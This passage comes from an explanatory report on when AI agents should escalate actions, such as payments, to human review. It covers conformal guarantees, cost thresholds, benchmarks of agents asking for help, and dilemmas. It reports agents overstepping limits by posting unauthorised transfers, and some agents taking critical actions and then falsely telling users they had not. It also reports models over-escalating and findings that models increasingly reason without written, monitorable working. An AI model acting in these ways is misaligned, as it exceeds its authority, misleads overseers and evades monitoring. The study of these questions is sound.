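An overall guarantee may give no protection against rare harms. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the method may leave out the correct label in a share *α* of all cases, and harmful cases make up a share *π*, it is guaranteed to keep the correct label for at least 1 − *α*/*π* of the harmful cases, or for none if that number is negative. For the payments agent, *α* is 10% and *π* is 0.2%, so the company could meet its 90% guarantee and still let every harmful payment through.

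Li and colleagues found a milder version of this in data on 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. After they adjusted one model's scores to the death rate in this group, the share of patients sent for review fell from 100% to 42.5%. Overall coverage (how often the remaining labels include the correct one) fell only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the rule would have cleared 39% of the patients who died, with no human review.

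The usual remedy is to set separate cutoffs for harmful and harmless cases. Singh and colleagues tried this on 15 datasets, including card fraud and truck failures. With a coverage target of 90%, the ordinary method covered only 30.5% of rare cases on average, and less than 1% on the truck data with some models. Separate cutoffs raised the average to 92.2%, but left 38.3% of cases for a person to review. The paper also reports large cost savings, but these are harder to assess because it gives two average costs for the same baseline, 0.340 and 0.510.

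Setting separate cutoffs also requires enough labelled examples of harm. Li and colleagues calculate that for a 90% guarantee, a company with eight or fewer harmful cases can't clear anything automatically. By the same formula, it needs at least 19 harmful cases to clear anything with a 95% guarantee, and 99 with a 99% guarantee. The payments company could collect 99 examples of fraud within weeks, but waiting for 99 catastrophes would be unacceptable. Even with enough cases to set a cutoff, the guard may not separate harmful cases from harmless ones well enough to save much work. In the lung cancer data, a rule with separate cutoffs would have cleared 1.7% of the patients who died, down from 39%, mostly because it would have sent 95.6% of all patients for review.

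Other conformal methods limit losses instead of counting errors. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) offers one guarantee on the expected total loss and another on the average loss per case that the system handles alone. A company with a fixed fraud budget might prefer a limit on the total, though that limit could still allow a few very risky payments through without review. Both guarantees require a known maximum loss.

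### Costs that nobody can price

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that their rule assumes known, fixed costs. A company can estimate the cost of a duplicate refund from its records, but it would have to guess the cost of an agent leaking every supplier's bank details. If it guesses $1 million, a $5 review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak is above one in 200,000. The company would find it very hard to show that a guard's probabilities are that accurate. If it checks *n* actions and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. To get below one in 200,000, it would have to check 600,000 actions, two months of the payments agent's work, and find no errors.

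As c_w grows, the threshold approaches 100% and the guard escalates almost everything. The threshold rises more slowly when reviewers are weak, but it still approaches 100%. Turan, for example, set the cost of missing the most dangerous actions at 50 times the cost of a false alarm. On a set of deliberately hard coding actions, the lowest-cost policy was to escalate nearly all of them. Turan chose the 50:1 ratio without measuring it, and notes that a less extreme ratio would give a different answer.

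The drift comes partly from treating the cost of review as fixed. In Elkan's card example, the bank's profit on a legitimate purchase grows with the amount, so the bank should never refuse a purchase with less than about a 2% chance of fraud, however large. Delaying a $1 million payment likewise costs more than delaying a $100 one, and reviewers' time becomes more valuable as the queue grows. Counting those costs would keep some large payments out of the queue, but it wouldn't help much with an action like deleting the company's ledger, where a delay costs almost nothing and a mistake could be ruinous.

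A company can also set a limit instead of putting a price on errors or reviews. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits the share of cases that a system may decline to classify. *CORA* (2026), which describes a safeguard for agents that operate phones, limits the rate of harmful actions among those the agent carries out. But that rate counts a $20 duplicate refund the same as an emptied bank account.

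### Tiers of stakes

Companies can avoid pricing the worst outcomes by first sorting actions by how much harm they could do. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, defines risk as impact × (1 − confidence), which has the same form as the expected loss in the basic rule. Sarker also sets an impact limit above which the system may not act alone, however confident it is. The framework is conceptual, and Sarker tested it only on synthetic data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule, under which an agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system with four levels of autonomy, from acting freely to being completely blocked.

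For the payments agent, tiers might look like this.

| Stakes | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A $15 refund to the original card | Run without review |
| Ordinary | A payment to a known account, where a mistake costs about $500 | Escalate if *p* is below the calculated threshold |
| Severe | A large payment to a new account | Always wait for approval |
| Unacceptable | A change to the guard's own rules | Always block |

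Managers setting up the tiers have to agree on which harms are worse, but they don't have to put a price on the worst ones. But similar actions can get very different treatment if they fall on opposite sides of a tier boundary. Someone also has to assign each action to a tier, and several low-stakes actions can together cause severe harm.

The company can use its records to help decide when a fixed rule should replace the calculated threshold. If it has checked 30,000 payments and found no errors among those the guard rated safe enough to run, it has decent evidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000. If each review costs $5, that supports using the formula for mistakes that cost up to $50,000. For more expensive mistakes, the formula requires a lower error rate than the company has evidence for.

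The $14,200 transfer is below that limit, but the company still has good reason to require approval. Few of those 30,000 payments would have gone to a new account whose details arrived by email, so the guard's accuracy on routine invoices is weak evidence of its accuracy on a payment like this one.

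## How well AI models judge when to ask

The cost rule needs a probability that the proposed action is right, which the guard has supplied so far. The agent could instead estimate this probability itself and ask a person whenever it falls below the threshold. The agent may have an advantage because it has read the invoice, the email and the purchase order, while the guard may receive only part of that. But this works only if the agent's estimates are roughly accurate and the agent acts on them.

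### Eight models and four kinds of decision

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether raters called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. (A fifth dataset, of moral dilemmas, served as a robustness check.)

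In each test, the model first received a case and a "signal", a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on cases of that kind. For a loan, the signal might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The baseline prompt gave no costs, so each model relied on its own default for when to escalate.

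All eight models escalated less often as the accuracy in the signal rose, but some escalated far more than others at the same accuracy. To compare them, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%, which they call the model's implicit threshold. A model usually escalates when the accuracy is below its threshold and acts when it is above.

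The cost rule can convert each implicit threshold into the cost of a mistake that would justify it. If a review costs $5, a threshold of 81% is right when a mistake costs about $26.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $33 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $56 |
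| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no cost is high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no cost is high enough |

None of these defaults would suit payments where a mistake costs $500, which need a threshold of 99%. GPT-5-mini would usually make a payment that had a 60% chance of being right. A threshold above 100% means the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy, so the model escalates most cases whatever the signal. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because several models' escalation rates rose and fell instead of falling steadily, a pattern that a straight line fits poorly.

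Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 percentage points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's was 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that moved its agent to a bigger model from the same developer could therefore get a much longer or shorter review queue, even with the same instructions.

### Confidence without a signal

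DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the signal to find out each model's estimate of its own accuracy. They inferred this from how often the model escalated instead of asking it for a number. For example, if a model escalates 30% of loans without a signal, and also 30% when the signal gives an accuracy of 85%, they would infer that its estimate is 85%. The method assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's confidence, which may not be quite true.

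By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition, or 66%. Their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Overconfidence was also largely unrelated to the implicit threshold. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimates, yet its threshold was over 100%.

GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but in individual conditions they ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. No single correction would fix both errors. A company that wanted to use an agent's confidence as a trigger would have to compare it with the agent's record separately for each kind of payment, and do so again whenever it changed the model.

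### Stating the costs and showing the arithmetic

Some of this is easy to improve. The researchers told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the signal was below 75% and acted when it was above. They also tried letting the models reason longer before answering.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
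|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither extra reasoning nor cost information helped much alone. With extra reasoning but no cost information, its predictions improved, but it escalated less and too often acted when it should have deferred. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250, but the gain from combining the two changes is large in both models.

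Training worked better still. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations, teaching it to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. If the signal gives 80% accuracy and an error costs 4 times as much as escalating, the expected cost of acting is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 times the cost of escalating, so the model should act. With the original wording of the costs, the trained model made the right choice in 100% of tests at cost ratios from 2 to 50, including those on film ratings, which it had never trained on.

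The model had learned to use a known accuracy, but it still couldn't estimate its own. When the researchers removed the signal, its score fell to about 84% on the hotel and loan data. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the rest of the calculation correctly. An invented figure matters little at a ratio of 50, because the threshold is 98% and escalating is nearly always right. At a ratio of 4, where the answer depends on the figure, the model was right only 48–68% of the time.

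In most real work, nobody gives the agent that number. The payments company could supply one for routine cases, such as the share of past payments to existing accounts that were correct, but it has no such record for a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. The models in this experiment were also fairly weak by the standards of late 2026, and each case was a single yes-or-no prediction, whereas an agent partway through a long task first has to notice that there is a question to ask.

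### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy in ordinary use sampled 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks got harder. On the most complex tasks, the ratio was more than two to one, according to a repost of Anthropic's summary by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals. Claude also asked more than twice as often on those tasks as on the simplest ones, so how often it asks depends to some extent on difficulty.

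As users gained experience with Claude, they approved more of its work automatically but also interrupted it more often. People with around ten sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions and interrupted Claude in 5% of turns. For experienced users, those figures were over 40% and about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching for trouble. That shift makes the agent's own questions more important, since they are among the few remaining points where it stops before acting.

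People most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical context or to correct it (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions presumably answered questions that Claude should have asked. But counting the questions an agent asks can't show how many it failed to ask. Measuring that requires knowing in advance where the agent should stop, and several benchmarks from 2026 provide this information.

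### Tests with known gaps

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told what "quick" means. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, a language model that gave the missing fact only if the question was about one of these gaps. These are the results for the database tasks, where "solved" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

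| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. The drop in solved tasks exaggerates how poorly the models ask, because a task counts as solved only if the model closes every gap. A model that finds each of four gaps 61% of the time will find all four in about 14% of attempts. The share of gaps found is more useful for designing a trigger, but it is also low.

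The GPT models mostly failed by carrying on with wrong assumptions, and they hardly used the option to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised the problem, but in 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues class as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and still submitted an answer.

Asking everything at the start wouldn't solve this. When Claude had the task description but no access to the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, down from 61%. Most of the gaps became visible only after the work began. Similarly, a payments agent may not discover that two purchase orders match one invoice until it looks for them.

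*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was fine to carry out, and the other contained a single reason to stop, such as a conflict in the instructions or a failed check. Stopping could mean refusing or asking a question. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but only 59.1% of those they should have stopped.

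Being better at completing tasks doesn't seem to make a model better at stopping when it should. Within the same pair of tasks, a model that completed the safe version was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the version where it should. Newer Claude and Gemini models stopped correctly more often than their predecessors, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek lines got better at completing tasks and worse at stopping.

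In some of the failures, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 posted unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took the critical action and then told the user it hadn't, so a company that relied on the agent's reports would count those runs as successes.

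Liu and colleagues found no sign that agents take more care when an action changes something in the world. Models stopped correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing data or sending something, and on 61.8% of those that only required a report.

### Judging an action and taking it

Many tests of caution show a model a proposed action and ask whether to go ahead. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether the answers predict behaviour. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged 48 proposed actions and then received the same situations as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked the user less often during the tasks than its judgements had indicated. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose asking in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in 4.2% of the tasks.

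The two settings differed in several ways. When the models carried out the tasks, the prompt didn't mention permission, and they had to come up with the action themselves. The experiment doesn't show which difference caused the drop. Real agents work under conditions much like those in the tasks, so quizzing an agent about hypothetical payments is a poor way for a company to estimate how often it will ask for permission.

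People also disagree about when an agent should ask. Pochampally had three computer science students label 156 scenarios, and they were unanimous on only 79. The models were stricter than the students when the user's instruction no longer asked for the action. In the twelve scenarios of this kind, the rate at which models went ahead fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, but most of the students would still have let the agent act in eight of them.

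Written rules made a large difference. When Pochampally gave three of the models policies that settled whether to ask, their accuracy was 97.3–100%, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that a sentence stating whose files were involved removed most of the guards' misses. The instruction to phone a supplier before changing bank details belongs in the agent's prompt as well as the guard's.

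The newest models may be better at judging when to ask. *Empty Commitments* (2026) measures a related problem, how often models promise things they can't do, such as remembering a request in a later conversation. In its tests, GPT-6.1 Sol did this in 4.4% of responses, against 45.9% for small open models, and it usually explained openly what it couldn't do. When it had a scheduling tool, it often asked before using it. However, GPT-6.1 Sol graded its own replies, and making an honest promise is easier than spotting a gap in the middle of a long task.

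It also seems possible to train models to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. The model got better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database work also improved its questions on programming work, and vice versa, so it had probably learned something more general than a list of topics to ask about.

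### When the agent's request should count

An agent's request is most useful when the agent has information the guard lacks. Anthropic's guard doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so a similar payments guard couldn't detect that an invoice and a purchase order give different totals. The agent has both documents, and if it asks which total is right, the company should stop the payment and find out, even if the guard's risk score is low.

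A sensible rule is that a request from the agent can always add an escalation, but its confidence or silence can never cancel one. If the guard stops the $14,200 transfer and the agent is 99% confident that the payment is fine, that confidence shouldn't release it, because it may come from the forged email. The rule also limits the harm from an agent that argues for its own actions, since its arguments can only lead to more review.

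An agent's requests for review shouldn't be the only trigger, as a rough calculation shows. The payments agent proposes 20 harmful actions a day. If it requested review for 61% of them, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 found gaps in the database tasks, about 12 would reach a reviewer and eight would go through. At GPT-5.4's rate, 15 would go through. The two-stage guard lets through about three. An agent might be better or worse at noticing fraud than a missing definition, but it would have to notice about 83% of harmful payments to match the guard.

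The agent's requests could serve as an extra trigger and catch some of the three forgeries that the guard misses. If the agent's mistakes were independent of the guard's, requests at a 61% rate would catch about two of the three. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since a good forgery is likely to fool both.

Requests also use up reviewers' time. The guard's 57 alerts leave room for 93 more cases a day, so the agent can ask about fewer than one in 100 of its actions. An agent that asked a needless question about 1% of harmless payments would exceed that limit, adding about 100 cases a day. The relevance figures from HiL-Bench don't help predict whether the agent would stay under the limit, because every task there contained several real gaps, while most payments contain none. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that the best moment for one agent to ask depends on how busy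 the person is and what other agents need from them. Timing requests this way works for questions about convenience, but for possibly fraudulent payments it would mean less protection on busy days.

The kind of question an agent asks also affects whether a reviewer's answer lets it proceed. When Pochampally answered agents' questions with a plain "yes", the agent went ahead after 97.5% of simple requests for permission, but after only a third of questions about timing. If an agent asks whether to pay now or wait for a credit note, a reviewer can't tell it which to do by clicking "approve".

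As a backup for agents that have doubts but don't ask, a monitor could read the agent's written reasoning and escalate when it shows that the agent is stuck, as Claude's reasoning did in many of the HiL-Bench failures. Using the reasoning only to add escalations would avoid the problem that led Anthropic to hide this reasoning from its guard.

This backup is likely to get weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are declining. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are declining faster than the institute expected. One sign is that models can do more without writing out their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*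 (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for models tested earlier.

At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability grows as the underlying models get better at predicting text. They expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models become more intelligent. Neither result shows that agents hide doubts about invoices in ordinary work, which is different from solving a maths problem silently. But deciding whether an invoice looks right takes far less than 40 minutes of thought, so a capable agent could do it without writing anything down. A monitor that searches the agent's written reasoning for doubt would then find nothing to escalate.

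## Telling a real dilemma from ordinary uncertainty

The payments agent may need a person for three different reasons. One is that it lacks a fact, such as whether the supplier behind the $14,200 invoice has really changed banks. A phone call settles that, and anyone who makes the call should get the same answer.

The agent may also have all the facts and still get the answer wrong. Suppose two invoices from one supplier have different numbers but list the same goods. A careful accountant could tell from the order and delivery records whether the second is a duplicate. The agent might misread those records, but the right answer doesn't depend on who reads them.

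The remaining case is a dilemma, in which informed people would disagree about what to do. Suppose criminals encrypt the company's files and demand $200,000 to unlock them. Paying might save the business, but it would also reward the criminals and help fund their next attack.

Experts have disagreed about the closely related question of whether governments should ban such payments. In 2021 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit, published the work of a task force of more than 60 experts from industry, government, law enforcement and civil society (Security Magazine, *New ransomware task force seeks to disrupt ransom payments*, 2021). According to IST's *Combating Ransomware*, they agreed on discouraging payments but not on banning them. Supporters of a ban argued that attackers would move on if nobody could pay, and that ransoms fund crimes such as human trafficking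 and terrorism. Opponents argued that attackers would test a ban by targeting hospitals and local governments, and that some victims would pay in secret.

This dispute was partly about facts, such as how attackers would respond, and the task force later opposed a ban, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Facts can also remove the dilemma for a single company. IST recommended that victims look for alternatives before paying, since they may still have usable copies of their files. A company with working backups has little reason to pay. Otherwise, someone has to weigh the survival of the business against harm to future victims, and even exact figures for both wouldn't establish how much each should count.

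### Why more information may not settle it

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang describes a test for choices like this. A diner tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. If they were equally tasty, adding whipped cream to the pie should make it tastier than the sorbet. But the diner may still have no preference, even though they clearly like the pie better with cream. In that case, the original desserts weren't equally tasty, and the diner didn't lack information, having tasted both.

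The same test works for payments. Suppose the company is short of cash and can either pay a small, struggling supplier on time or pay a large one early for a $400 discount. The treasurer can't say that either is better. If they were equally good, raising the discount to $420 would make paying the large supplier better. If the treasurer still can't choose, the difficulty is how to weigh helping the small supplier against saving money, and more facts about the discount won't help.

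A guard's probability doesn't distinguish these situations. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that a model split 50–50 between two options may be uncertain, may rate them as equal, or may face values with no fixed exchange rate. (A minority of philosophers think that all hard choices come down to ignorance, a view Wang rejects.)

Not every hard choice needs to go to a person. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is fine when choosing between, say, a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, and that a self-driving car would be dangerous if it handed every hard choice to its driver. Chang is stricter in *Human in the Loop!*, accepting a coin flip under uncertainty but holding that the merits of the options never justify one in a hard choice. Wang's view is easier for the payments company to work with because it lets the company consider the stakes and the time available.

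### Accuracy and authority

The cost rule assumes that people are worth consulting because they are likely to catch the agent's mistakes. This is a good reason to ask an accountant about a possible duplicate invoice, but it weakens as the agent improves. If the agent became better than the accountants at spotting duplicates, the company could stop asking them.

Another reason the directors should decide about the ransom is that they answer for the company's money and conduct. An agent that had read years of board minutes might be 99% sure they would pay. Even if it was right, sending the money without asking would take the decision away from them.

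A confidence threshold can't detect a real dilemma. In the model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use, the correct answer is by definition whatever the person prefers. High confidence therefore means that the agent, by its own estimate, is likely to predict the person's choice correctly, not that it has permission to make that choice. Increasing the penalty for mistakes doesn't fix this, because the rule assigns no penalty to a correct prediction.

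Wang suggests that people may want to make some value trade-offs themselves even if AI agents could, but does not say which ones. Chang gives the example of autonomous weapons, where a machine may not decide by itself to bomb a village.

The reason for an escalation also affects who should receive it. Any clerk can phone a supplier, but the ransom demand should go to the directors, not to the next free reviewer. A recommendation with an "approve" button may be enough for a duplicate invoice, but for a dilemma the directors need to know the options and what each would sacrifice.

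People can also use their authority in advance. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies for ranking patients, some giving more weight to equal access across regions and others to short transport times. The researchers ruled out the policies that were worse in every respect and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once policymakers choose one, software can rank the patients for each new organ. Similarly, the treasurer could decide before the next cash shortage which suppliers the company pays first, giving the agent a rule to follow.

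### How much reviewers disagree

In Turan's test, three simulated reviewers sorted 125 coding actions into safe, needing approval and blocked. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. That is about halfway between 0, the level expected by chance given how often they used each label, and 1, full agreement.

Most of the gap came from the pragmatic reviewer, who called almost twice as many actions safe as the cautious reviewer did. On a similar measure for pairs of reviewers, the cautious reviewer and the third, who was strict about compliance, scored 0.71. The pragmatic reviewer scored 0.42 and 0.47 when paired with the other two.

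Some of the disagreement came from the study's design, because Turan designed the simulated reviewers to differ and chose many actions that were hard to judge. Of the 125 actions, 54 were ambiguous, such as installing a software package, and 23 were disguised or hostile. People reviewing ordinary work would probably agree more often.

Much of this disagreement also isn't a dilemma in the sense used here, because the reviewers differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. A company can settle that with a policy on whether agents may install packages without approval, and the question then has a right answer.

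People can disagree about what to do even when they know the facts. In a small test in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas with the consequences written out. They agreed almost perfectly on what would be best for the person described (a kappa of 0.92), but much less on which action was preferable (0.32 to 0.36).

Disagreement can also have more ordinary causes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that most disagreements between people comparing AI responses came from factors such as vague tasks and different tastes in style, rather than simple noise. If two reviewers disagree about a payment, the company should first check whether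 they had the same facts and followed the same policy. If they did, and neither made a mistake, they have probably found a dilemma.

### Disagreement between models

Designers can also compare AI models with each other, which is cheaper than asking several people. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to find conflicts in the written rules that developers train them to follow. They took random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats.

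Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests, as measured by the spread of these scores.

The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules, with three models as judges. All five answers failed the check in 0.7% of cases where the answers were similar and 9.7% of cases where they differed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. For instance, an instruction to assume that users mean well can conflict with a restriction on risky information.

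Disagreement is therefore a useful but rough clue. Even among the most divisive requests, at least one model passed about 90% of the time. Agreement among the judges was only moderate (a kappa of 0.42), often because they interpreted the rules differently. The models also sometimes agreed when the rules conflicted, so a disagreement trigger wouldn't have fired. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the rules told them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

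*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) found a similar pattern with five newer models. They all gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 moral scenarios, and the other 21 were mostly ones that philosophers also dispute. When the models reasoned before answering, the average number of model pairs that agreed on those 21 rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. The statistical evidence for this increase is weak, but if it is real, a trigger based on disagreement between models could miss some dilemmas when the models reason more.

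### Whether one model can recognise a dilemma

A single model might detect a dilemma without any comparison. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this in an appendix, with data from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save. In one scenario, the car will kill two elderly pedestrians unless it swerves, but swerving would kill three passengers. Six models predicted what a person had chosen and then decided whether to act on the prediction or escalate.

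The models escalated 68–100% of these dilemmas. Their predictions were right only 39.5–71.4% of the time. A signal about accuracy made little difference to how often most of the models escalated. Even Qwen3.5-9B, which in the main tests usually acted once the stated accuracy passed 56%, escalated 68% of the dilemmas when given the signal and 71% without it.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as a sign that the models recognise questions with no objectively correct answer. But the appendix has no life-and-death cases with an obvious answer for comparison, so the models may have been reacting to the mention of deaths, which would be absent from a choice between two suppliers.

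The models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) were much more decisive. They chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and they rarely flipped a coin when given that option, while people did so in all sorts of cases. After training on people's decisions, four models flipped more often, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. The two studies had only one model in common, Llama 3.3 70B, and handing a decision to a person isn't the same as leaving it to chance. Still, a model's hesitation seems to depend heavily on the topic and the options it gets, which makes it a weak trigger for sending dilemmas to humans.

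### When models agree and are wrong

Models trained in similar ways may agree because they share a mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

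Suppose one guard misses 10% of harmful payments and another misses 5%. If their errors were independent, 0.5% of harmful payments would get past both. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' answers, 2.1% would get past both, about four times as many.

Using models from different families may not help much. In one comparison, based on readings of the models' internal activity, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Each model's error rate also matters, and a more different model may be less accurate.

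Agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), programs passed 95.2% of the time when a panel of models was unanimous and 52.9% when it was split. Agreement is weaker evidence on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight candidate answers matched. These unanimous answers were wrong 13–22% of the time on three standard tests and 79% of the time on a much harder one.

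A trigger that sends a question to a human whenever any model disagrees is safer than a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including about nine in ten of those the majority got wrong. However, with 15 models, at least one will also disagree on many easy questions.

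In a dilemma, models may agree on something that divides people. In several of the contested kidney cases, most of the models preferred the patient whom most people did not. If all the models favour the same supplier in a cash shortage, a disagreement trigger will not fire, even if the company's managers would disagree about the choice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more errors, so better models may not solve this.

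Wang proposes that an agent score its options several times, each time with a different but defensible weighting of its aims, and treat the choice as hard if the results conflict. Suppose the company's managers think paying the struggling supplier on time is worth somewhere between $200 and $600 to them. If the other supplier's discount is $100, every weighting favours paying the struggling supplier, and if it is $900, every weighting favours taking the discount. At $400 the results conflict, so the agent sends the choice to the treasurer. Raising the discount to $420 doesn't settle the choice, so it also counts as hard under Chang's test. Wang hasn't tested the idea, and it works only if someone has already identified the competing aims and a reasonable range of weights for each.

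### A list of reserved decisions

A written list of decisions reserved for people covers part of the gap, because it applies no matter how confident the models are or how much they agree. The payments company's list might look like this.

| Reserved decision | Who decides | Fact that can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a ransom | The directors | Any payment in cryptocurrency |
| Choosing which suppliers to pay late | The treasurer | Bills due exceed the cash available |
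| Settling a legal claim | The head of legal | The payee has an open dispute with the company |
| Forgiving a customer's debt | The finance director | A balance falls without a payment |

The last column is included because applying a list of principles still takes judgement. A ransom could arrive as an invoice for "data recovery", and an agent that took the invoice at face value wouldn't realise that the list covered it. A fact such as the use of cryptocurrency is easier to check, but a trigger based on it will also stop some legitimate payments and miss a ransom paid through an ordinary bank account.

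To find dilemmas nobody has thought of, the company could run past payments through several models and have a person read the cases where the models disagree, much as Zhang and colleagues used disagreement to find gaps in written rules. Reading a random sample as well would turn up some cases where the models agreed but a manager would have objected.

Some entries can come off the list later. After ten similar cash shortages, the agent may be able to predict the treasurer's choice almost perfectly. The treasurer could then turn those decisions into a rule for the agent to apply, but the agent shouldn't make that change itself just because its predictions are accurate.

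## What repeated alerts do to reviewers

Every trigger described so far, including a list of reserved decisions, sends a case to a human reviewer. The cost rule treated *h*, the share of wrong actions that reviewers catch, as fixed. In practice, *h* tends to fall as alerts accumulate and most of them prove harmless, a decline researchers call alert fatigue.

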